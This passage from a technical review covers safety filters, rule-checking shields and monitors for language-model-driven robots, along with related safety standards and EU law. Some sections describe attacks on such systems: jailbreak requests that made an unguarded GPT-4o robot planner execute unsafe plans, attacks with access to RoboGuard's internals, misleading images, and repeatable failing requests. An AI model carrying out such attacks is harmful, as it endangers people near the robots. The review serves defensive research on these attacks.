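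The filter applies the barrier condition at 679 points on the arm and the held object. To cover the surface between the points, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between points. Using a grid with 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and one with 1-centimetre cells for the task area cuts the computing time from 262 milliseconds to 8.5.

The table compares these filters with the unfiltered π0.5 model in simulation. The other teams produced the VLSA results by re-running it with some parts changed. Park and colleagues used a stand-in for VLSA, a fixed ellipsoid positioned from the simulator's exact data.

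| Test | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: VLSA or stand-in | Collisions: new filter | Completed without collision: no filter | Completed without collision: VLSA or stand-in | Completed without collision: new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |
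| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Agarwal, six conditions, five with moving obstacles | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% | 29.4% | 44.9% | 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 76.9% | 27.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Each row is a fair comparison, but the rows can't be compared with one another because the teams count collisions differently. Agarwal, for instance, counts a collision in any episode where the hazard moves more than a millimetre. If only recorded contacts between robot and hazard count, the collision rate in the six conditions is 53.9% without a filter and 13.2% with one.

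All the new filters prevent many collisions, and updating the obstacle's position makes a large difference when obstacles move. But even the lowest rate in the table means a collision in about one episode out of eleven, which is far more than the word "guarantee" suggests.

### Which parts are proved?

Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the filter keeps both the arm and the held object free of collisions if the object stays fixed in the gripper, fits inside an assumed bounding volume and starts clear of all obstacles. The sensors must also detect every obstacle without underestimating its size, and the motors must follow the commanded speeds.

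Each condition can fail in practice. An object the robot picks up is resting on a surface, so it doesn't start clear of everything. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that the barrier condition pulls the system back towards the safe set. This is mathematically true, but being pulled back towards the set is a weaker guarantee than never having left it.

They explain the remaining 8.8% similarly. Some obstacles were never in view, some objects slipped in the gripper, and sometimes the simulator registered contact with an invisible shape slightly larger than the visible object, which disturbed the arm's motion. The theorem still stands because one of its assumptions failed in each case, but the collisions happened even though the simulator's sensors were noiseless.

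Agarwal distinguishes proof from measurement more explicitly than most papers on the subject. The barrier conditions keep the modelled parts of the arm safe if the hazard stays still, its shape and position are known exactly, the arm starts in a safe state, and a safe command always exists. The working system does not reliably meet any of these assumptions, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. When no safe command exists, the software executes the VLA model's original command, so the filter offers no protection when the situation is most dangerous. KNOWS at least stops the robot.

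Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin and not a formal certificate. On the geometry alone, they are too modest. Their function is

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − s_R − s_O,

where c_R and c_O are the centres of the ellipsoids around the robot's hand and the obstacle, n is a direction of length one, and s_R and s_O measure how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction. If h is positive, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. The guarantee is lost elsewhere. The filter predicts the change in h with a straight-line approximation, the ellipsoids come from imperfect images, and a separate controller decides how the joints carry out the command.

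KNOWS also depends on the VLA model in a way that the other filters don't. If an attack or a mistake makes the model steer towards the wrong object, the attention head may well point to that object, and the filter then removes it from the list of obstacles. The protection therefore doesn't hold for every command the model might give.

### Moving hands and stalled tasks

Agarwal measured how much of a filter's benefit is lost when the recorded position of a hazard is out of date. The filter kept 82% of its original benefit when the hazard had moved 25 millimetres from its recorded position, and 28% when it had moved 50 millimetres. A hand moving at 1 metre a second covers 50 millimetres in one control step of Agarwal's system, a twentieth of a second. The moving hazards in the tests were twenty times slower, at 50 millimetres a second.

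Better perception would prevent only some collisions. In one of the moving conditions, Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, and the collision rate fell from 22.4% to 18.4%. Most of the remaining collisions must have other causes, such as unguarded parts of the arm or steps without a safe command. Identifying the wrong hazard is rarer but harder to notice. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected a different object.

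Wilkinson and colleagues tested moving hazards on a real Franka arm. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras updated the map of the workspace 40 times a second, and the filter ran 150 times a second on top of a π0.5 model that had learned to put a banana in a bowl. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm completed the task twice, and h stayed positive throughout. The trial shows that a whole-body filter can run fast enough to work with a VLA model on real hardware, but one trial can't establish a collision rate. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the filter can only handle obstacles up to a certain speed, because the map lags behind fast objects and the arm may not be able to retreat fast enough.

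In Agarwal's tests on a small physical arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

As that small loss suggests, a filter can prevent harm by keeping the robot from finishing its task. In simulation with still obstacles, Agarwal found that 1.5% of episodes ended safely but unfinished without a filter, and 21.9% with one that covered the hand, wrist and forearm. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0% in tasks where the target object varied. Sometimes the VLA model kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch. The model plans as if its last command had been carried out, and it cannot account for the filter's correction within a chunk.

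A handover makes the conflict unavoidable, because an arm that keeps a 20-centimetre margin around the person can never put a screwdriver in their hand. Wilkinson and colleagues remove from the obstacle map the objects that the robot is meant to pick up and the places where it is meant to put things. For the arm at the bench, that would mean removing the hand, the part of the person most likely to be hurt. Agarwal notes that tasks involving intended contact need something other than a keep-out zone. For a handover, this could be a limit on speed and force near the hand.

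### Hazards that are not obstacles

A filter that measures only distances also misses other dangers. A robot arm can hold a mug of boiling water well away from someone and still tip it so that the water runs across the bench into their lap. It can also deliver the wrong medicine slowly, smoothly and without hitting anything. If the right and wrong bottles have the same size and shape, no function of positions and speeds can distinguish the two deliveries.

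Researchers have tried to learn h for such cases from examples. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, taught a filter to prevent spills. A robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, and people labelled camera images according to whether sweets had spilled. One network learned to predict how the scene changes with each action. Another learned a value V that satisfies

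V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where ℓ(s) is negative if the scene s already shows a spill, s′ is the scene after the next action, and the maximum is over all possible actions. V is thus the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot acts as carefully as it can from now on. If it is negative, a spill is unavoidable.

The way a filter uses V affects how often the robot completes its task. The unfiltered policy spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. A filter that switched to a cautious fallback whenever V came too close to zero prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%. A filter that used the same V to make the smallest sufficient change to each action also prevented every spill, and it raised the success rate to 80%. Much of the stalling is therefore due to abrupt switching rather than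 caution itself.

Sixty trials without a spill are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues state that relying on learned components rules out a formal guarantee. The barrier condition protects a machine only if h is correct, so someone would have to verify the networks that h depends on. Those networks take camera images as input, which brings back the problem the filter was supposed to avoid. Even for the tiny learned safety functions in the verification competition, tools found errors in half the cases.

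A single filter might serve many purposes if users could describe each hazard in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained to take an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle" along with the camera images. In a task where a simulated arm moves a block past several objects, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, while the success rate fell from 100% to 40%.

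Perception errors don't explain the remaining collisions, because a version that received the objects' exact positions also collided in 46% of episodes. In a related test, the collision rate doubled from 26% to 52% with objects that the filter had not encountered in training. Tabbara and colleagues consider the results promising but state that the approach guarantees nothing. Their filter also processes images with part of π0.5. If a robot used the same model as its policy, an altered image that misled the policy might also mislead the filter.

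The labels are another weak point, because a filter trained on them would learn their mistakes. A person can label a few thousand images of spilled sweets, but not every kind of accident. Tabbara and colleagues therefore asked eleven vision-language models whether images showed a violation of a stated rule, such as an object that the robot had knocked over. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and correctly passed 95.2% of the harmless scenes. Another model recognised 85.6% of the violations but raised a false alarm on almost two thirds of the harmless scenes.

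A spill is visible once it has happened, but when a robot delivers the wrong medicine, every image can look normal because the error is a mismatch between the bottle and the prescription. To catch this error, a system has to compare the planned delivery with a written record before the arm moves.

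## Can the language model's plans be checked against written rules before they run?

A written rule such as "give a bottle only to the patient named on its prescription" can prevent the medicine mix-up that a distance filter would miss. A computer can apply such a rule only to named actions, which a model provides when it outputs a plan, a short program or a named skill such as deliver(bottle_2, bed_4). Rule checking suits planners better than policies because the joint positions that a VLA model outputs aren't named actions.

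### Two rules for the arm

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, describes how facts may change from step to step. Each basic fact, such as "move" or "stop", is true or false at a given step. The operator G means "at this step and every later one", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step".

Two rules for the arm at the bench show how it works. The first is "never move while the gripper is open above a person":

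G((open ∧ above_person) → ¬move).

The second is "after a stop signal, stay stopped until released":

G(stop → (¬move W release)).

W stands for "weak until". The arm must not move until the release comes, and must stay still forever if it never comes. The ordinary "until", U, would also require the release to come eventually, which is up to the person.

A computer can check the first rule from the current step alone. The second rule depends on what happened earlier, so software turns it into a state machine with two states.

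| State | Signal at this step | May the arm move? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No stop | Yes | Free |
| Free | Stop | No | Held |
| Held | No release | No | Held |
| Held | Release | Yes | Free |

Suppose the plan is to reach, retract and reach again, and someone presses stop just before the arm retracts. The state machine checks each movement with a single table look-up. It accepts the first reach, switches to Held when stop is pressed, and rejects the retraction. It accepts the second reach only if the stop has been released by then.

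The table omits the case in which stop and release arrive at the same step. In that case the formula allows the arm to move, because the waiting ends as soon as it begins. Most people would want the stop signal to take priority, and replacing "release" with "release ∧ ¬stop" achieves that. This kind of gap is easy to find when there are only two signals.

A checker of this kind can't enforce every LTL formula. No finite recording can show that the arm broke the rule "eventually put the screwdriver down", because the arm might still do so later. Engineers therefore have to give such a rule a deadline.

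### A game against the environment

A rule check, like the switch to a fallback controller, has to come early enough to prevent a violation. If the arm needs one more step to stop, and a person puts a hand under its open gripper while it is moving, the arm will break the first rule whatever the checker does.

A shield is a checker that avoids such dead ends by blocking or replacing any proposed step that would break the rules or make a later violation unavoidable. Its designers look ahead for these steps when they build it. Shield synthesis builds a shield automatically by treating the problem as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the signals, such as where the hand is, and then the arm chooses an action. The arm loses if it ever breaks a rule.

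The software solves the game backwards, starting by marking as lost every state in which the arm has broken a rule. It then marks as lost any state where the environment can make a move after which every action open to the arm leads to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe because the arm can answer any move by the environment with an action that leads to another remaining state. The shield accepts any action that leads to a safe state and replaces any other.

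At the bench, the search marks every state in which the arm is moving with an open gripper and a hand could be underneath by the next step. If engineers assume that a hand can appear anywhere at any time, the shield will block every movement with an open gripper. For the shield to be useful, they have to assume a limit, for example that a hand moves at most 20 centimetres per step. The guarantee then holds only for people who stay within that limit.

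No shield exists when the environment can always force a rule violation. This would happen if the second rule used the ordinary "until", because the person might never press release.

Synthesis can take a lot of computation because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of signals, but it happens before deployment. It also needs a model of the robot and its surroundings. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that such models are often approximate or missing.

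### A shield for a walking robot

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes spoken-style commands such as "trot slowly and turn left". The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into 17 bits, which encode the foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and any disturbance.

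The example rules limit speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, forbid galloping on steep slopes, and forbid jumping when the battery is low. Other rules limit the environment, for example by letting the slope change by at most two levels per step. Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against using the same method to generate the whole controller because a model of the terrain and the robot's footing would have been either far too simple or too large to solve.

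Without the shield, the commands broke the rules 495 times in 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, or about once per run. When a language model planned the route in place of a person, the number rose to 560. With the shield, the commands never broke the rules, as the proof predicts, so the test mainly checks the software. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, out of a control period of 20 milliseconds. The paper also reports 3.6 milliseconds per step for the language model, which is hard to explain unless many steps share one translation.

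Rodríguez and Sánchez also tried odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield changed about 7% of the resulting actions, and the average speed fell from 11.0 to 7.1. If speed is on the 15-level scale, changing 7% of the actions can lower the average by only about one level. Either the model proposed slower actions in the shielded runs, or Rodríguez and Sánchez count interventions in some other way. It is therefore unclear how much the shield reduces speed.

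The executed commands are guaranteed to obey the written rules for every permitted sequence of sensor readings, whatever the language model outputs. The guarantee doesn't cover ice that the sensors report as flat ground, and it doesn't show that speed level 3 is slow enough to prevent a fall. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave perception errors and physical robots to later work.

### When a language model writes the constraints

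A rule such as "do not harm anyone" must be interpreted for the current scene before it can be turned into a state machine. RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose GPT-4o-based planner issues commands such as goto and inspect.

A separate copy of GPT-4o receives a description of the robot, a text map of the scene and three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. It doesn't receive the user's request, so malicious wording in the request can't reach it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints in LTL. If the map includes a person, for example, it may write G(¬goto(person_1)).

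Ordinary software then turns the constraints into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the next stage as a repair that keeps as much of the user's plan as safety allows, but the algorithm they print returns either the whole plan or the safety constraints alone.

The guard's simulated tests used 70 harmful requests, each in three kinds of environment. Under the attack that worked best on the unguarded planner, the robot executed 92.3% of unsafe plans without the guard and 2.3% with it. The rate with the guard rose to 5.2% when the attacker had full access to the guard's internal state. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a physical robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without the guard and none with it, although 35 trials can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 8%.

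The proof covers only the plan check. If the constraints are right, any plan that passes is safe in the sense they define, however the planner produced it. But no theorem shows that GPT-4o writes the right constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped it from reasoning step by step, the rate of unsafe plans in an office-building test rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They attribute the rise to worse constraints, since the check had not changed.

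Even their example of good constraints contains a mistranslation. GPT-4o reasons that a robot that goes to a doorway must leave immediately so as not to block it, and writes

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)).

F means "now or at some later step", so the robot could stand in the doorway for an hour before leaving. A rule requiring it to leave immediately would need X, which means "at the next step".

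### Asking a person

A request can be ambiguous even when the rules are clear. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each step y a probability f(y). The robot keeps every step for which f(y) reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

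The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the technique that CertVLA applies to whole runs. People label the correct option in 400 example scenarios. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold so that the correct option reaches it in at least 341 of them. For a new scenario from the same source, this gives

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 0.85.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the threshold then drops and the robot asks more often. In one comparison, a robot using GPT-3.5 asked in 86% of cases and one using Google's PaLM 2 asked in 67%, but both met the target.

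For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each scenario by the lowest probability given to any correct step. In a test with a target of 75%, a real arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of 50 trials and asked for help in 92%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, since the guarantee doesn't cover carrying out the plan.

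A target of 85% still allows about one wrong choice in seven. Raising it to 99.9% would require at least 999 labelled scenarios, and with exactly 999, the threshold would be the lowest probability that the correct option received in any of them. One very confusing scenario could then set the threshold so low that the robot would ask about almost everything.

The guarantee is an average over scenarios from the same source as the calibration examples, but an attacker doesn't choose scenarios at random. An attacker who finds one of the 15% of requests that fail can repeat it, and the robot may fail every time. The guarantee also no longer applies if the robot moves to another workshop, because the scenarios then come from a different source. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a planner to ask for help less often, reports that coverage held in one test with a different set of missions. That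 is encouraging, but the theorem gives no reason to expect coverage to hold in other new settings.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the model's text input describes every relevant object and that the person answers faithfully. At the bench, the person answering the arm's questions may want to misuse it.

### Scoring actions with a learned monitor

VLA models don't produce named steps that a rule could refer to, so some researchers train a second network to judge each action chunk before the robot executes it. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its training labels from simulation, where another network estimated how much each chunk would help or harm the task, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects. The label "invalid" therefore means that a chunk is likely to spoil the task, and many such chunks wouldn't hurt anyone.

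On held-out examples, the monitor passed 2.0% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. When it rejects a chunk, the VLA model generates another. Across four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several chunks did not consistently improve the success rate, so the improvement comes from the scoring.

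These gains are useful, but they come without a proof. Suppose that one chunk in a hundred is invalid and that the arm at the bench makes 18,000 policy queries an hour. If the monitor passes 2% of invalid chunks, three or four would get through every hour. An attacker who could cause the monitor to make errors might get many more through, since the monitor uses the same camera images as the policy.

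The monitor is also designed to skip the first 20 steps of a task and, if five candidates in a row fail, to let the robot execute the one with the best score. A shield would have to substitute a safe action after those five failures. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds, nearly twice the time that the arm's processor has free between policy calls.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

A rule check protects people only if the formula means what its author intended. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to translate 15 written requirements, five times each. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the translations were correct.

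The models did worst on a requirement that allowed an action except under two conditions. A bench version would be "the arm may move except while a hand is under the gripper". A translation with the models' typical error is

G(¬hand → may_move).

This formula permits movement when no hand is present but does not restrict the arm when one is. A checker that enforced it perfectly would accept every movement. Only 17% of the attempts to translate the original requirement were correct. Four of the six models failed all five times, so taking a majority vote among repeated translations by the same model would not have helped.

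Time words cause similar trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a model that read "unless" as a plain "if not" when it meant "until". Suppose the arm's second rule were "after a stop signal, stay stopped unless released". The same misreading would give

G((stop ∧ ¬release) → ¬move),

which forbids movement only while the stop signal is on. Once the person let go of the button, the arm could move again.

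Automatic tools are much better at finding formulas with bad grammar than formulas with the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with grammar checks and retrieved examples, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds automatic repair. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studies errors in linking the words in a rule to the names the robot's software uses. For example, a request to take the "bookbag" to "shipping" has to become an action on `backpack` and `loading_dock`.

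| System | Correct form | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *LTLGuard*, with the Mistral-7B model | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Lang2LTL, an earlier method, on warehouse tasks, tested by English and colleagues | 100% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, on the same warehouse tasks | 100% | 95.0% |

In the first two rows, "correct form" means a computer can parse the formula. In the last two, it means the logical structure is right. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are comparable. They suggest software can largely solve the naming problem when it has a fixed list of objects and actions to choose from.

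A small set of permanent rules for one workbench doesn't need automatic translation, because an engineer can write the rules, test them on example runs and have colleagues review them. When a language model helps translate rules into formulas, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that a person inspect any formula containing an "if-then", and suggest a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Human review is hard to use with RoboGuard, because it generates new constraints as the scene changes.

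Even a perfect formula depends on sensor data. For the arm's first rule, a joint sensor can reliably show whether the gripper is open, but determining whether it is above a person requires a camera or another detector. If the detector misses the person's hand, the checker allows the movement. RoboGuard similarly depends on its map. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' demonstrations, the map contained no person at first, so the guard had no constraint about people. It blocked the robot from approaching someone only after the mapping software had detected them.

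The medicine rule also depends on perception. If the camera software misreads the label on bottle 2, the plan deliver(bottle_2, bed_4) can pass the check and bring the patient the wrong medicine, even when the prescription and the formula are correct.

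## What do safety standards, laws and official guidance ask for?

A developer who combines certificates, safety filters and rule checkers still has to satisfy the people who approve, insure or buy the machine. Those people rely on official texts that mostly call for tests, a documented safety argument, or a separate safety function that works whatever the AI does.

### Advice for plants and utilities

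*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. This is the most direct official statement about language models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the NSA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It is for owners of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water-treatment plants.

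It gives unreliability as the reason, including the tendency of such models to invent plausible falsehoods. A robustness certificate would not resolve this objection, because a model can give the same invented answer even when its input changes slightly.

The guidance also sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, which divides a plant's equipment into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. This sorting describes common practice and doesn't forbid other uses. A VLA model that steers a robot arm would be at about level 1, far below the levels where the agencies expect language models.

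CISA and its partners warn that AI may miss the strict deadlines of operational technology, which matters most when the AI takes part in control. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. That advice is hard to follow literally for a fast machine, because nobody can approve five action chunks a second. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The alternatives they suggest include safety thresholds and independent sensors that create points where a person can step in.

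Every AI-enabled process should also have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation. For example, the arm at the bench could make a verified stop, and the person would then fetch the screwdriver. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant switches back, and add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures.

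The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI standing access to the plant. The NSA's (2025) summary adds the qualifier "where appropriate". This arrangement suits a model that predicts when a generator will need repair, but it can't work for a robot's policy, which has to send commands into the plant. All of the advice is voluntary.

### How rarely may a safety function fail?

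IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, covers electronic systems that protect people from machines and industrial processes. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. In an example from 2024 slides by the Norwegian university NTNU, sensors measure the pressure in a pressure vessel, a programmable safety controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the flow. A hazard analysis determines how dependable the whole chain has to be.

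The standard expresses this as a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that operate continuously or are needed more than once a year, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop the function from protecting anyone.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest permitted rate, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years of operation |
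| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

If a VLA model queried 18,000 times an hour were itself a SIL 2 safety function, and any query could cause a dangerous failure, the permitted chance of such a failure would be about 1 in 18 billion per query.

These rates were designed for random hardware failures. Safety engineers call a neural network's mistakes systematic failures because they come from the design. If the network misses a grey glove in poor light, it will probably miss it whenever those conditions recur. IEC 61508 controls such failures mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test software. These methods fit machine learning badly because a model's behaviour comes from data more than from a specification. The current second edition, from 2010, advises against using artificial intelligence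 to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Inside or outside the safety function?

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers a way to classify AI in safety-related systems. It informs developers but imposes no requirements. According to the report, some existing safety standards forbid AI altogether. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts the report's text unchanged.

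It starts with how the machine uses the AI. The examples in the right-hand column apply its definitions to systems like those described earlier.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The KNOWS filter, which uses a VLA model's attention to decide what counts as an obstacle |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model that helps diagnose a faulty distance sensor |
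| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A language model that drafts a rule in temporal logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy whose movements trigger the protective stop |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy that engineers have separated completely from the stop |

The second question is how far engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One system can contain components of different classes. The software library that multiplies a network's matrices may be class I, while the deep-learning model itself, according to the report, will probably be class II or III.

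No class III technology has a recognised route to approval at levels A to C. At level D, the ordinary rules apply to the safety function regardless of the AI's class. The report allows a model to keep learning while in use only at level D.

A small network such as those in ACAS Xu might qualify for class II, since verification tools can prove or disprove every property in the benchmark. A multi-billion-parameter VLA model looks more like class III. A smoothing certificate would add evidence about one property, robustness to small input changes, but class II requires methods for every property the safety function depends on.

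The boundary between levels C and D is therefore crucial for the arm, and easy to cross. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that keeps steering towards the person triggers the protective stop more often, which may wear out the brakes and gives the stop more chances to fail. One way to argue for level D is to design the stop as if the policy headed for the person on every call. The safety calculation then doesn't rely on the model behaving well, so an attack on the model can't invalidate it.

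The third edition of IEC 61508 will build these classes into the standard. According to the draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, it will apply to class I software, and to class II software together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not list class III software, but a note allows engineers to assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs it. A manufacturer might therefore correctly advertise a SIL 2 processor that runs an unapproved model. The standard also gives no final SIL to part of a safety function, which rules out a "SIL 2 language model" that developers could add to any robot.

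The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is also in preparation. Its first part will set requirements both for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

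Deliberate attacks receive less attention. The draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in hazard analysis and take measures against foreseeable threats, but BSI directs readers to separate cybersecurity standards for the details. Those standards deal largely with access to networks and devices. An attacker can put a misleading sticker on a workbench without a password, so the safety team and the security team could easily each leave this kind of attack to the other.

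### Robots, cars and aircraft

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, focuses much more on the functions that protect people, such as emergency stops, speed limits and separation monitoring, than on the program that plans the robot's movements. The previous edition normally required these functions to have no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the same limit as SIL 2.

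In separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. The required distance allows for the person's movement, the robot's movement, braking and sensor error. Unless the system measures the person's speed, engineers assume the person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If it takes a total of 0.3 seconds to detect the person and stop the arm, the person's movement alone adds 48 centimetres to the required distance. A robustness certificate for the arm's VLA model would not shorten the required distance, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model.

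Road-vehicle standards deal more with errors that happen when nothing is broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards from the limits of a function that works as designed, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI, and its opening clauses tie it to the ISO 26262 series (ISO, 2024). Manufacturers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and support that argument with evidence, most of which comes from tests but which could include a robustness certificate.

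In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. They follow its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In that paper, EASA asks developers for learning assurance, a documented process that covers the training data, the training itself and the behaviour of the finished model, including its stability when inputs change. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also studied formal methods as a way to provide some of the evidence for learning assurance. That makes aviation more receptive to mathematical certificates than most sectors, but the proposals don't require them.

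### A standard for mathematical proofs

Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, deals directly with the kind of certificate that verification researchers compute. Published in 2023, it describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. These properties include stability over a stated set of inputs, how strongly the output reacts to changes, which inputs influence it, and which states a system controlled by the network can reach.

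The standard helps developers and assessors agree on what has been proved, over which inputs and by what method. It doesn't set a minimum certified radius or require any product to have a certificate. A developer could use it for a small network that processes a distance sensor's readings, but not for a full-size VLA model, which current verification tools can't handle.

### What European law requires

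Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't require a mathematical proof of robustness, and because the duty applies to the system as a whole, a developer might meet part of it with a fallback controller.

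These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity and water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A type of system already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a model whose developer keeps retraining it may not stay exempt for long.

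The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15 and most of the AI Act's other high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet. Until they do, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

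Critics fear that workers will lose protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change deeply concerning because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them. The law supports this description, since the new rules must reflect the relevant requirements from the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15 and give a level of protection consistent with the Act. But the critics are right that this protection depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

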